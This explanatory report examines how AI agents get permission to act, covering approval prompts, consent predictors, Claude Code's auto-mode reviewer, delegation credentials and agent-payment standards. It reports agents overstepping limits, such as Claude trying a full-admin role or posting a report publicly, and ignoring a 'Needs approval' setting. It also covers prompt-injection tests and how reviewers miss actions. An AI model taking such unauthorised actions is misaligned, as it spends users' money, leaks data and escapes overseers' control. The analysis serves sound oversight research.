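If the booking tool states the cancellation terms, a rule against non-refundable purchases meets the first condition but not the second. The traveller may want to think about a $460 flight but not about a $12 museum ticket. They could allow non-refundable purchases under $50 and choose "ask" for the rest, leaving one or two questions worth answering. "Book a hotel I'd like" meets neither condition, and translating it better would not make it enforceable.

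Yan suggests that software could help people find these narrower rules. After a user approves several messages to the same person, for example, it could offer to allow that recipient and keep asking about new ones. The user would confirm or reject the rule. Before people choose "ask," Yan would also show them examples of the prompts they would get and an estimate of how many. For actions that can be undone, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel without requiring an answer.

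A user who chooses "ask" is deciding how to be consulted, a choice similar to the "meta consent" that Danish researchers have studied for health data. People are entitled to make that choice, but it doesn't limit the agent. In Yan's experiment, "ask" rules let through twice as many overreach actions as they stopped. A traveller who chooses "never" for spending above $1,200 has a cap, while one who chooses "ask" will see a prompt for the $1,500 package, perhaps after approving a dozen smaller things, and may well approve that too.

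## Letting a model decide what the user would allow

People approve too many prompts, and when they can set rules, they mostly choose to keep being asked. Another option is to let a model answer for them. It might predict what a particular user would say, or review each action and block those that look dangerous or unrequested. Developers also train the agent to stay within its instructions, so that fewer actions need blocking. These methods save the user work, but it is less clear whether any of them amounts to the user's permission.

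### Predicting the user's answer

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could learn a person's privacy choices well enough to make those choices for them. They recruited 205 people in the US and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could share with a tool for a task such as booking travel or managing taxes. For each piece of data, they could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that occasion only. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

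The predictor first looks for people who have made choices similar to the user's and bases its predictions on what they chose, much as a shop recommends products. It then passes its most confident predictions to a language model, along with the user's earlier choices, age group, education, gender and stated attitudes to AI and privacy. The language model makes the final decision.

On questions held back from training, the predictor matched people's choices 85.1% of the time. A program that always shared would have scored 69%, because 5,244 of the 7,563 choices were to share. When the predictor had no record of a person's earlier choices, it scored 66.9%, slightly below the program that always shared, although it refused most of the requests that people would have refused. With answers to one to four earlier questions, it scored 77.7%.

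It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people never wanted to share, and withheld 14.8% of what they were always willing to share. If the traveller in the trip example would refuse to give their date of birth to 12 of the 36 companies, about two of those 12 would get it anyway at the 15.2% error rate. A wrong refusal might only lead to an extra question or a delay, but the traveller can't take back a wrong disclosure.

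Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of data:

| Type of data | Predictions that matched the person's choice |
|---|---|
| Fitness goals | 100% |
| Travel destination | 95.5% |
| Accommodation details | 95.4% |
| Travel itinerary | 75.9% |
| Travel history | 63.2% |
| Payment details | 59.1% |

People disagree more about sharing sensitive data, so it is harder to predict one person's choices from other people's. The predictor refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people would have allowed. It also would have disclosed 28.6% of the travel history that people wanted to keep private.

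Some people are also much harder to predict than others. The predictor got every choice right for about one person in eight, but averaged 69.7% accuracy for the fifth of users it predicted worst. It was right 49% of the time for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

Wu and colleagues suggest letting the predictor decide only when it is confident and sending everything else to the user. A strict confidence threshold raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but the predictor then decided only about a quarter of the choices. The choices tested were also the easier ones, because the test left out every answer that applied to one occasion only. On average, participants gave a permanent answer to just 45% of requests. So nobody knows how well the predictor would do when a person hasn't made up their mind, which is presumably when they would most want help.

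A more basic problem is that the predictor learns from people's choices, and people often choose badly. Participants who wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on choices like these could learn the misunderstanding as if it were a preference. Wu and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept and say that a real product would also need ways for users to correct it and revoke permissions.

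### How auto mode checks an action

An automated reviewer doesn't need to know much about the user, since it mainly checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user requested it. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and later on every plan. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, so the mode is no longer only for programmers.

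Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed order of checks, in which the first one that applies decides what happens:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or force a prompt. It sets aside "allow" rules that are broad enough to let through almost any command.
2. It lets the agent read files, and edit those in the project folder, without review. There are exceptions for some protected locations, and for the first time the agent reads something outside the folder.
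3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands.

If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the job.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. According to Anthropic, removing the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and removing the results keeps hostile text in files and web pages away from it. But this also leaves the reviewer with less evidence. If a traveller asked a similar system to cancel "my hotel" and the agent cancelled booking 4471, the reviewer couldn't check whether the agent had looked that number up or invented it.

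In the version Anthropic described in March, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, which Anthropic tuned to block too much. It then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. On 10,000 actions from employees' real work, the quick judgment alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two steps together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

Anthropic instructs the reviewer to read permission narrowly. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. To clear a block, a user has to name the action and the detail that makes it risky, and the approval normally covers one action. A travel reviewer with the same policy wouldn't treat "go ahead and book" as permission for a non-refundable fare, but it would accept "buy the $460 non-refundable flight".

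Users can also set limits in the chat. If someone writes "don't push", meaning "don't upload your changes", the reviewer blocks uploads until the user lifts the limit. This might have saved Summer Yue's emails, because a second model would have checked the agent's actions against her instruction not to act. However, the reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation before each decision, so they can disappear when the software summarises a long session. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for users who need a guarantee.

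The reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets somewhere external. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The maker of an MCP tool can also mark it as requiring an answer from the user, in which case Claude Code bypasses the reviewer and prompts the user directly. If an airline marked its purchase tool this way, Claude Code would ask the traveller about the ticket even if the reviewer would have approved it.

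Auto mode returns to ordinary prompts after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. It resumes once the user approves the prompted action. These thresholds work well against an agent that keeps attempting things it shouldn't, but they don't help when the reviewer is too lenient, because it then rarely blocks anything.

Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. This is reasonable in programming, where the user can often change a file afterwards. But for the traveller, a question about refunds is probably the most valuable one the program could ask.

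The reviewer also checks some delegated work. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a subagent, the reviewer checks the instructions first, because in the subagent's transcript they would look like orders from the user. It then checks the subagent's actions, and finally its work and report. If the reviewer finds a problem at the end, the main agent still gets the report, but with a warning attached. In the trip example, a similar reviewer could check what the assistant tells the travel program to do, but not the program's dealings with the hotel, which happen on another company's computers.

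### What the reviewer misses

Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, but those commands were obviously dangerous. Anthropic also ran a harder test, using 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. Auto mode's reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence" as the user's consent. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed change to some code, and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

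This is a small sample and an early version, but the model failed at working out what the user had agreed to. That ability is supposed to make a model better than a fixed list of forbidden commands. Judging danger is the easier half of the job, and a list can do some of it.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped on AmPermBench, a set of deliberately ambiguous requests. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different kind of workload and don't regard the two figures as contradictory. Anthropic has since improved the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that tested it with synthetic attacks. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns that this is not an estimate of how much it misses in ordinary use.

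In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from ordinary use, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The grading model scored actions from 0 to 10 on how much harm they did and on how explicitly the user had asked for them. "Serious" meant a harm score of at least 7, which is about as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. The gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

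Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomised comparison. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. For example, each mode could have had the same number of sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If Anthropic's safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common in both modes. The real numbers may be very different, but Anthropic's article doesn't give the totals needed to rule this out. A trial that randomly assigned consenting users to a mode and graded a random sample of their sessions would be much more convincing.

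Like people who read prompts, a reviewer also can't always tell from the text of a command what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several reviewers on 682 programming tasks in which carrying out the request naively would cause harm. Without a reviewer, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With reviewers that judged the text of a command, the rate ranged from 14.8% for auto mode to 18.8%. However, auto mode ran with an agent and a reviewing model from other companies, so the study tested its design more than Anthropic's product.

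Their own system, Caper, reduced harm to 6.7%. It runs each command in an isolated environment without internet access, shows the reviewing model what changed, and then keeps or undoes the result. This approach suits files well, but it doesn't transfer easily to the trip. A travel program can't test a ticket purchase in isolation, because the purchase takes place at the airline. The nearest equivalent would be a final quote or a temporary hold, which would let a reviewer see the price and refund terms before any money moved.

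### Training the agent to stay within its permissions

It would be better if the agent didn't attempt forbidden actions at all. AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. Anthropic, for example, says the content of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

Under the January 2026 text, when an agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. Suppose a hotel's booking agent tells the travel program that the traveller has accepted a non-refundable rate. The hotel's agent can't accept anything on the traveller's behalf, so a program following this rule would check with the assistant before paying. The rule is sensible, but a program that can't reach the traveller or the assistant to check can only decline the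 rate.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "scope of autonomy" for agents that work independently, which covers which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it should stop and ask. The scope has the same weakness as a client's brief to a human travel agent, because the agent has to infer whatever the user didn't specify. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges this and expects an agent to fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

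The *Model Spec* also ranks instructions by their source, such as OpenAI, the developer of an app, or the user. Text that a tool returns has no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in it as information. If a hotel's page says that assistants must add the breakfast package, the travel program should treat this as evidence that the hotel wants to sell breakfast, not as an order from the traveller.

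These documents describe what the companies are aiming for but don't enforce it, so a model can break them, as OpenClaw broke Yue's instruction. How often this happens varies a lot between models. In the *Shall We Approve?* tests, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of the tasks without a reviewer, compared with 19.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash on the same tasks.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of whether agents obey instructions hidden in what they read. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each in July 2026. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automated reviewer reduced its rate to 5.83%, and no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before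 the results came out, so the ranking may not hold. Still, Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer, and in this test the choice of model mattered more than whether a reviewer was used.

But most overreach happens without an attacker. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked both attempts. In each case the agent was pursuing its assigned goal, so it is hard to train this behaviour away without also making the agent less persistent when an ordinary search fails.

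### A setting called "Needs approval"

Users can rely on these arrangements only if they know which one is operating. Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposals for letting individual users control an agent's permissions, along with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They checked whether each proposal required little work from the user, defined rules precisely, and enforced them in a way that gives the same answer every time. Many had one or two of these qualities, but none fully achieved all three. Five of the proposals predict suitable rules from the request and its context instead of asking the user for them.

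The commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings that they could find, and it opened a Gmail account without asking.

The Claude chatbot gave users three choices for each tool: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, then asked Claude for an email. Claude created the draft without asking them, and the browser's log showed that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. When they asked Claude why it had gone ahead, it said it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account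 of its own behaviour isn't very reliable, but the log supports the conclusion that something other than the user had decided no approval was needed.

A user who chooses "Needs approval" has said how they want to be consulted, and the product replaced that choice with a guess about what they would allow. An unsent draft does little harm, and a person who has just asked for one may not want to confirm it. There would be little to object to if the setting had been called "Ask when unsure". Users also could not turn off the guessing without removing Claude's access to the tool. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did better because its automated reviewer had a visible setting that was off by default, although it applied to every tool in a session at once.

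Michael and Roesner could only observe these products from the outside, and the products may have changed since. More broadly, they object that frequent prompts can create the appearance of control while a model makes some of the decisions without telling the user.

### Whose decision is it?

Suppose the traveller knowingly turns on an automated reviewer, and it lets the travel program buy the $460 non-refundable flight. One could say that the traveller authorized the purchase by choosing who would decide. People often delegate decisions this way. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient can leave every treatment decision to her physician, and Sheehan and colleagues think such delegation is informed if the person knows how the other party will choose. Anthropic publishes a long list of what its reviewer blocks by default, so a user can find out how it decides. The reviewer also bases its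 decisions partly on the user's words, much as a human agent's authority depends on what the principal has communicated.

But the reviewer mainly checks whether an action would do damage or go beyond the request. A $460 fare is not dangerous, and the traveller did ask for a flight, so a reviewer could approve the purchase without considering whether this traveller would want it, and that approval would not mean the traveller had authorized it.

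Many users also didn't actively choose the reviewer, because new sessions now start with it on. Anthropic is hardly hiding this, since Claude Code shows a notice the first time and users can switch modes with a keystroke or two. But when a user never thought about the default, the company made the choice, and it has its own interest in agents that run without interruption. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes.

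The traveller's instructions determine which purchases are authorized, and the reviewer's decision is only a guess about that. If the reviewer wrongly allows the $1,500 package, the traveller still hasn't authorized it, because they expressly ruled it out. If it wrongly blocks the $1,060 package, the traveller's authorization for that purchase still stands. The reviewer is therefore better understood as a useful safety measure than as a source of permission.

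Choices within the limits are harder to classify. If the traveller says "use your judgment about refunds", they have authorized the model's choice even if they would have chosen differently. That permission comes from the instruction, so a traveller who never thought about refunds has not given it, even if a second model checks the first.

If the traveller has let five insurers have their date of birth, a program that predicts they would allow a sixth can plausibly rely on that pattern, since it comes from the traveller's own conduct. A prediction based on what other people of the same age and education chose may be equally accurate, but the traveller has communicated nothing that the program could rely on.

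Manual approval is also imperfect, since a tired user's click is doubtful authorization. Referring uncertain cases back to the user doesn't fully solve the problem, because Yan's participants still approved nearly half of the overreach that an automated reviewer referred to them. A reviewer that stops a disastrous purchase helps the traveller more than a prompt they would have approved without reading.

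Products could at least record who made each decision. Michael and Roesner argue that agents must be transparent about when and how they use language models for permission decisions. For the trip, a log could mark each purchase as approved by the traveller, covered by one of their rules, or allowed by a reviewer. A traveller who disputed the $1,500 charge could then show that nobody had asked them.

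## Passing limited authority from one tool to the next

If only the traveller's assistant checks a $1,200 limit, nothing enforces it once the assistant hands the trip to the travel program. Engineers have therefore proposed sending the limit with the request in a signed delegation credential. Each company could verify the credential and tighten the limit before passing it on, but could not loosen it.

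### Why an ordinary access token fits a chain badly

OAuth access tokens, which programs attach to their requests after a user connects an account, work well when one app talks to one service, but their scope is often too coarse for a longer chain. *CAPMAS* (2026), a proposal for passing privileges between agents, describes a company whose agents need project files but, with a standard token, also get access to unrelated human-resources data. Similarly, the travel program might need three days of the traveller's calendar and get a token that covers every entry. Coarse scopes are partly due to habit, because an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests already lets programs request more specific access.

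Most access tokens are also bearer tokens, so anyone who gets hold of one can use it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is to tie the token to a secret key and require the program to prove it has the key with each request, so that a thief would need to steal both.

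It can also be hard to tell from a token who delegated to whom. A program can exchange its token for a new one meant for the next service. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, a token can have an "actor" field naming the agent as well as the user. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a new identity protocol for agents, is therefore too sweeping when it objects that the new token has no record of the original chain. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* also says that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it, so the field doesn't help much in practice. *AIP* also objects that only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token, so the travel program can't narrow its own token before handing it to a hotel site.

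Some users give the agent their password instead of a token, which NIST describes as a common pattern. The service may then be unable to tell the agent from the person, and the agent can do anything the person can.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an action at the end of a long chain, such as a request to one of the hotel site's suppliers, as "semantically detached from the original authorization".

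### Three signed records

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding the missing information to the login systems people already use. Their design has three records:

1. The traveller logs in to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's identities to other services. The provider issues a signed user ID token, as it does for ordinary logins.
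2. The traveller registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's maker does this automatically. The agent then has its own ID token, which can also describe what it can and can't do.
3. The traveller signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens. It lists what the agent may do and when the permission ends, and it can include an address where services can check whether the traveller has revoked it.

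An airline that receives all three tokens can check who the traveller is, which agent is acting for them, and whether the traveller permitted this kind of purchase. If someone attached the delegation token to a different agent, the references would no longer match and the check would fail.

Identifying the agent can prevent honest mistakes as well as fraud. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard disclaimer. With information about the agent's limitations, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

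The design also has drawbacks. Users may have to sign in separately for each service, and the OpenID provider could learn which services an agent uses and build a profile of its owner. South and colleagues suggest that verifiable credentials, signed statements that people can present without going through one central provider, would protect privacy better. But these would need extra work to match the existing systems' support for renewing and revoking tokens.

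When one agent delegates to another, South and colleagues suggest a kind of read-back. The first agent describes its limits in ordinary language, the second replies with a structured interpretation, and the user or the first agent approves it. If the assistant wrote "keep the whole trip under $1,200" and the travel program replied with "maximum per booking: $1,200", the assistant could correct the mistake before any payment. This catches misunderstandings, but the travel program could still confirm one limit and apply another.

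### Macaroons

Macaroons are tokens to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, that nobody can remove. The name is a play on cookies, which websites use to recognise logged-in users. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2017) complain in *Macaroons*, a set of slides on the design, that cookies are easy to steal and carry broad authority.

Caveats stay in place because of a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key with a piece of text to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can work out the right code, and the code doesn't reveal the key. Suppose a payment processor issues a macaroon for the trip and the travel program later narrows it:

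- code 0 = HMAC(processor's secret, "trip 82")
- code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "at most $1,200")
- code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "at most $500")

The travel program receives code 1 and uses it as the key to calculate code 2. It passes on code 2 and the text of the caveats, but not code 1. The recipient can add "valid for 30 minutes" by using code 2 as the next key. It can't remove the $500 limit, because it would need code 1 and can't calculate that from code 2. When someone presents the macaroon, the processor recalculates the codes from its secret and checks that the last one matches the code presented. Deleting or editing a caveat changes the result.

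The travel program can do all this without contacting the processor, which helps when it deals with many services quickly. But only someone with the processor's secret can check the codes, and anyone with the secret could also create a macaroon with no limits, so the processor can't safely share the secret with every airline. *AIP* considers macaroons suitable for simple cases within a single organisation's systems, where everyone who checks them is trusted. A similar format called Biscuit uses public-key signatures, which anyone can check without being able to forge them.

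Macaroons don't show who added which caveat. They are also still bearer tokens, so anyone who steals the narrowed one can use it, but only for a payment of up to $500 in the next half hour. A caveat is also useless if the company checking it doesn't understand it. For example, an airline can enforce a $500 limit, but probably not a rule against purchases the user would regret.

### Turning $1,200 for a trip into $500 for a flight

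Several companies involved in the trip need to check the permission, so suppose each party signs what it passes on with a public-key signature. The travel program has a $1,200 budget for the whole trip. It creates a credential that allows one payment of at most $500, within the next 30 minutes, for one flight from one airline.

| Who gives permission to whom | What the permission covers | What the recipient can verify |
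|---|---|---|
| Traveller to assistant | One trip, $1,200, until Friday | The traveller's signature |
| Assistant to travel program | The same trip and budget, travel companies only, 24 hours | Both signatures, and that the assistant loosened nothing |
| Travel program to airline | One flight, $500, this airline only, one payment, 30 minutes | All three signatures, the limits at each step, and whether the airline has already accepted this credential |
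| Airline to payment processor | A charge of $460 | That the charge is within the $500 limit and goes to the named airline |

Each permission in the table must be a subset of the one before it. If P₁ is the set of actions the traveller permitted and P₂ is the set the assistant passed on, every action in P₂ must also be in P₁. A credential must stay within every limit. If the travel program had 24 hours to act, it couldn't issue a $100 credential valid for two days, even though $100 is well below its budget.

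*AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that enforces this rule. The system treats an attempt to widen a permission as an invalid credential, not merely as a request to refuse. It checks a credential from the last link back to the first, confirming that each signature is valid, that each link is narrower than the one before it, and that no one has revoked any link. It repeats the whole check each time instead of relying on an earlier result. It also limits which kinds of agent may delegate to which, and how many times. For example, it could let the travel program delegate to airlines but not to another travel program.

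Restricting the credential to one airline also makes it much easier to enforce the limit of one payment. The airline can record the credential's serial number and refuse to accept it again. If the credential were valid at any airline, two airlines could each accept it once without knowing that the other had.

However, a permission can be narrower without being what the traveller wanted. By setting the limit at $500, the travel program allowed the $460 non-refundable flight and ruled out the $640 refundable one. Every signature is valid and every step obeys the subset rule, but the program decided about refunds without asking the traveller.

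Checking the whole chain can also reveal too much. If the earlier limits are in plain text, the airline can see that the traveller has $1,200 for the trip and that the program will pay up to $500 for the flight. It might then quote $495 for a $460 fare. South's OpenID paper discusses cryptographic methods for proving one fact without revealing the rest, which might let the airline confirm that it will be paid without seeing the budget. But combining these methods with existing identity standards remains a significant challenge, according to the paper.

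### When narrow permissions add up to too much

The subset rule limits each branch of the chain separately, so it doesn't limit the total. Suppose the travel program issues a $700 credential for the flight, a $600 one for the hotel and a $100 one for insurance. Each is within the $1,200 limit, but together they let the program buy the refundable flight, the hotel and the insurance for $1,240. Each company would check its own branch correctly but couldn't see the others. Ten $500 credentials would permit up to $5,000 of spending, even if all ten came from a permission to spend $1,200.

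One solution is to divide the budget in advance. The program could issue $500 for the flight, $600 for the hotel and $100 for insurance, which add up to $1,200. This works without any communication between the companies, provided the program does the sum correctly, which they can't check. But it's inflexible. The traveller may prefer to skip the insurance and take the refundable flight, so that the flight and hotel together cost $1,180. That is within the budget, but the flight costs $140 more than the $500 set aside for it. To move money from the insurance to the flight, the program must first make sure that the insurer can no longer charge the $100.

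The alternative is for one party, such as the card issuer, to keep a shared count of spending. Every payment would go through the issuer, which would reserve the money before approving a purchase and release it if the purchase failed. The issuer would also have to handle requests one at a time. If the airline asked for $640 and the hotel for $600 at the same moment, and the issuer compared each request with an untouched budget of $1,200, it would approve both, for a total of $1,240.

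The proposals for agents mostly leave it to other software to track total spending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that *AIP* includes a dollar limit that shrinks along the chain, but that this limit is a ceiling for each token, not a running balance, so the software that runs the agents still has to track the total. A draft standard called Transaction Tokens for Agents, which passes the identities of user and agent along the chain, doesn't specify a running balance either.

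A payment card with a $1,200 limit solves most of the problem of capping total spending. Other totals are harder to limit. A traveller might want no more than five companies to receive their passport number, but card issuers don't track how many companies have received it.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses delegation credentials called mandates. South's paper describes the two original types. An Intent Mandate contains the user's general instruction, and a Cart Mandate records approval of a specific purchase. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, describes a version in which mandates become "closed" at checkout, when they record the authorization of a specific amount for a finalised order.

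If the traveller is present, they can see the $460 non-refundable flight and approve it before the mandate closes. The airline then has good evidence that the traveller accepted this fare, and the traveller can use the same evidence if the airline charges more. This is much better than a card number, which is no evidence of what its owner wanted to buy.

But the traveller doesn't have to be present. According to the FIDO Alliance, version 0.2 of AP2 added "Human Not Present" payments, which let agents buy things using instructions the user approved beforehand. Under the original design, the agent could create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase met the conditions of the Intent Mandate exactly. The $460 fare meets the condition "at most $500 for a flight", so the closed mandate would look valid even if the traveller had never thought about refunds. Kaushik acknowledges that the authorization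 in a closed mandate may be the user's or the agent's. Anyone who later relies on the mandate should check which it was.

Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing over the protocol so that the protocol would not depend on one company's platform. A FIDO group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using it as a starting point for standards on purchases by agents. A separate group works on how users delegate actions to agents and on distinguishing the user's actions from the agent's. FIDO lists members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI as that group's first chairs. These companies have the expertise to make the standards work, but several of them also benefit when agents can buy more things with fewer interruptions.

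### The Salesloft Drift breach

A breach in August 2025 showed the risk of letting an intermediary hold broad tokens for many customers. Businesses used Drift, a chat tool owned by the software company Salesloft, on their websites and connected it to the customer databases they kept with Salesforce. Attackers stole Drift's tokens and used them to copy data from those databases. Google's threat researchers dated the copying to between 8 and 18 August and estimated that it might have affected more than 700 organisations, including the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

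Much of the data was business contact details, but some came from support requests, in which people had occasionally included passwords and access keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, although it had seen no sign that anyone had misused them. Most of the people who had chosen to contact Cloudflare for help had probably never heard of Drift.

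Salesforce's systems accepted the requests because the tokens were valid. Each business had agreed to connect Drift, so anyone checking a log of permissions would have found nothing wrong. Tokens with narrower permissions would probably have reduced the damage, since a chat tool rarely needs to copy years of support requests. The identity company Okta reported that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token against it but failed because Okta accepted the token only from approved internet addresses.

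On 20 August, 12 days after the copying began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, which cut off access for every affected business at once. Revocation stops misuse only after somebody notices it, so a token's other limits determine how much a thief can do before then.

### Expiry and revocation

An expiry time limits the damage from a stolen credential even if nobody notices the theft. If the traveller cancels the trip five minutes after the program issues the 30-minute flight credential, and the airline doesn't check for cancellations, the credential remains usable for another 25 minutes. A token that lasts a year would remain usable for almost a year after the cancellation.

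Short expiry times are awkward for tasks that take days, such as waiting for a fare to fall. Software can renew tokens automatically, but a program that can renew its access for a year effectively has a year's access. It is better to keep the longer permission in one well-protected place and create a 30-minute credential from it when a suitable fare appears. The airline and its subcontractors would then hold only the 30-minute credential.

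If the available fare no longer fits the permission, the program must ask the traveller for a new decision. An OpenID standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication lets it send a request to the traveller's phone, with a short description of the purchase, and continue other work while it waits.

Revocation is harder in a long chain. South's paper calls it largely unsolved for tokens that holders can narrow without contacting the issuer. The traveller can cancel the assistant's permission, but the travel program may already have given credentials to an airline and a hotel, and neither has any reason to check whether the original permission still exists. *AgentCap* proposes checking every link for revocation each time someone uses the credential, so that cancelling the first link would disable all the later ones. But the airline then needs up-to-date information about revoked permissions,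 so it loses some of the convenience of checking a token on its own.

The OpenID Foundation is also developing ways to send cancellations. Its Shared Signals Framework lets companies notify each other of security events in near real time, and another protocol lets an identity provider send a command such as "Unauthorize" to a service. These should work well for services the provider already knows about. But the travel program may have chosen the hotel site five minutes ago, so someone must also tell the provider that the site is involved.

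Because cancellations may arrive late, South recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. In the trip example, a credential for one payment of $500 can cost the traveller at most $500 after they cancel it. Enforcing the limit again requires someone to count the uses, which is easy if only one airline can accept the credential.

The paper also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. If only the credentials are revoked, the agent may still be registered with several services, and someone who had taken control of it could try to regain access. Companies can remove agents centrally, as they do with departing employees, but an ordinary traveller who deletes an assistant has to rely on the platform to remove its identity properly.

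### Where the proposals stand

OAuth became widely useful partly because companies agreed on one version of it. They haven't yet agreed on a standard way to delegate authority to agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises many of the internet's protocols, has received proposals, but they are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire within six months unless someone updates them. Submitting one doesn't mean the IETF endorses it.

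Several of the drafts build on OAuth instead of replacing it. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), submitted in July, combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation over several steps. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, whose July version is by Kasselman and others (2026), also aims to reuse existing standards. Both July drafts expire on 7 January 2027. A March draft, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026), would add a field that records each delegation in a verifiable form, which would directly address the lack of history criticized in *AIP*.

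In August, a draft by Kumar (2026) proposed requiring the user's consent at the start and a narrower token at each later step. The draft explicitly excludes payments and budget ledgers, so even if every company adopted it, someone would still have to keep the shared count.

Drafts can also expire. The March version of *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), which was intended to become a formal standard, was set to expire on 17 September. The IETF lists another proposal, *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, which covered delegation chains and human oversight, as expired. Ideas from expired drafts often reappear in later ones, but a company that wants to build a product today has to guess which ideas will last.

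The OpenID Foundation's paper is a review and an agenda, not a standard. It concludes that existing OAuth systems work well when one organisation controls the agent and the tools, but may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries or delegate to other agents, both of which happen in the trip example.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) explain that NIST began with companies' own agents because companies have more control over them and the systems they use. A later phase might cover agents that act for individuals, and the first phase wouldn't cover outside agents from untrusted sources. This order makes sense for a laboratory project, but it postpones the traveller's situation. Booth and colleagues also ask how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can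 fully predict what it will do, and how to connect its actions to a human's authorization.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST (2026) has since published general guidance on protecting tokens, finalised on 15 September. Jadhav (2026) reported that it covers how organisations issue, verify and revoke tokens. But the agent project was still open for comments in November, according to the page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence").

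A company can therefore build much of the chain in the table today with signatures, narrow tokens and short expiry times. It can't yet assume that an unfamiliar airline or hotel's systems will be able to interpret the resulting authorization.

### What a signature proves

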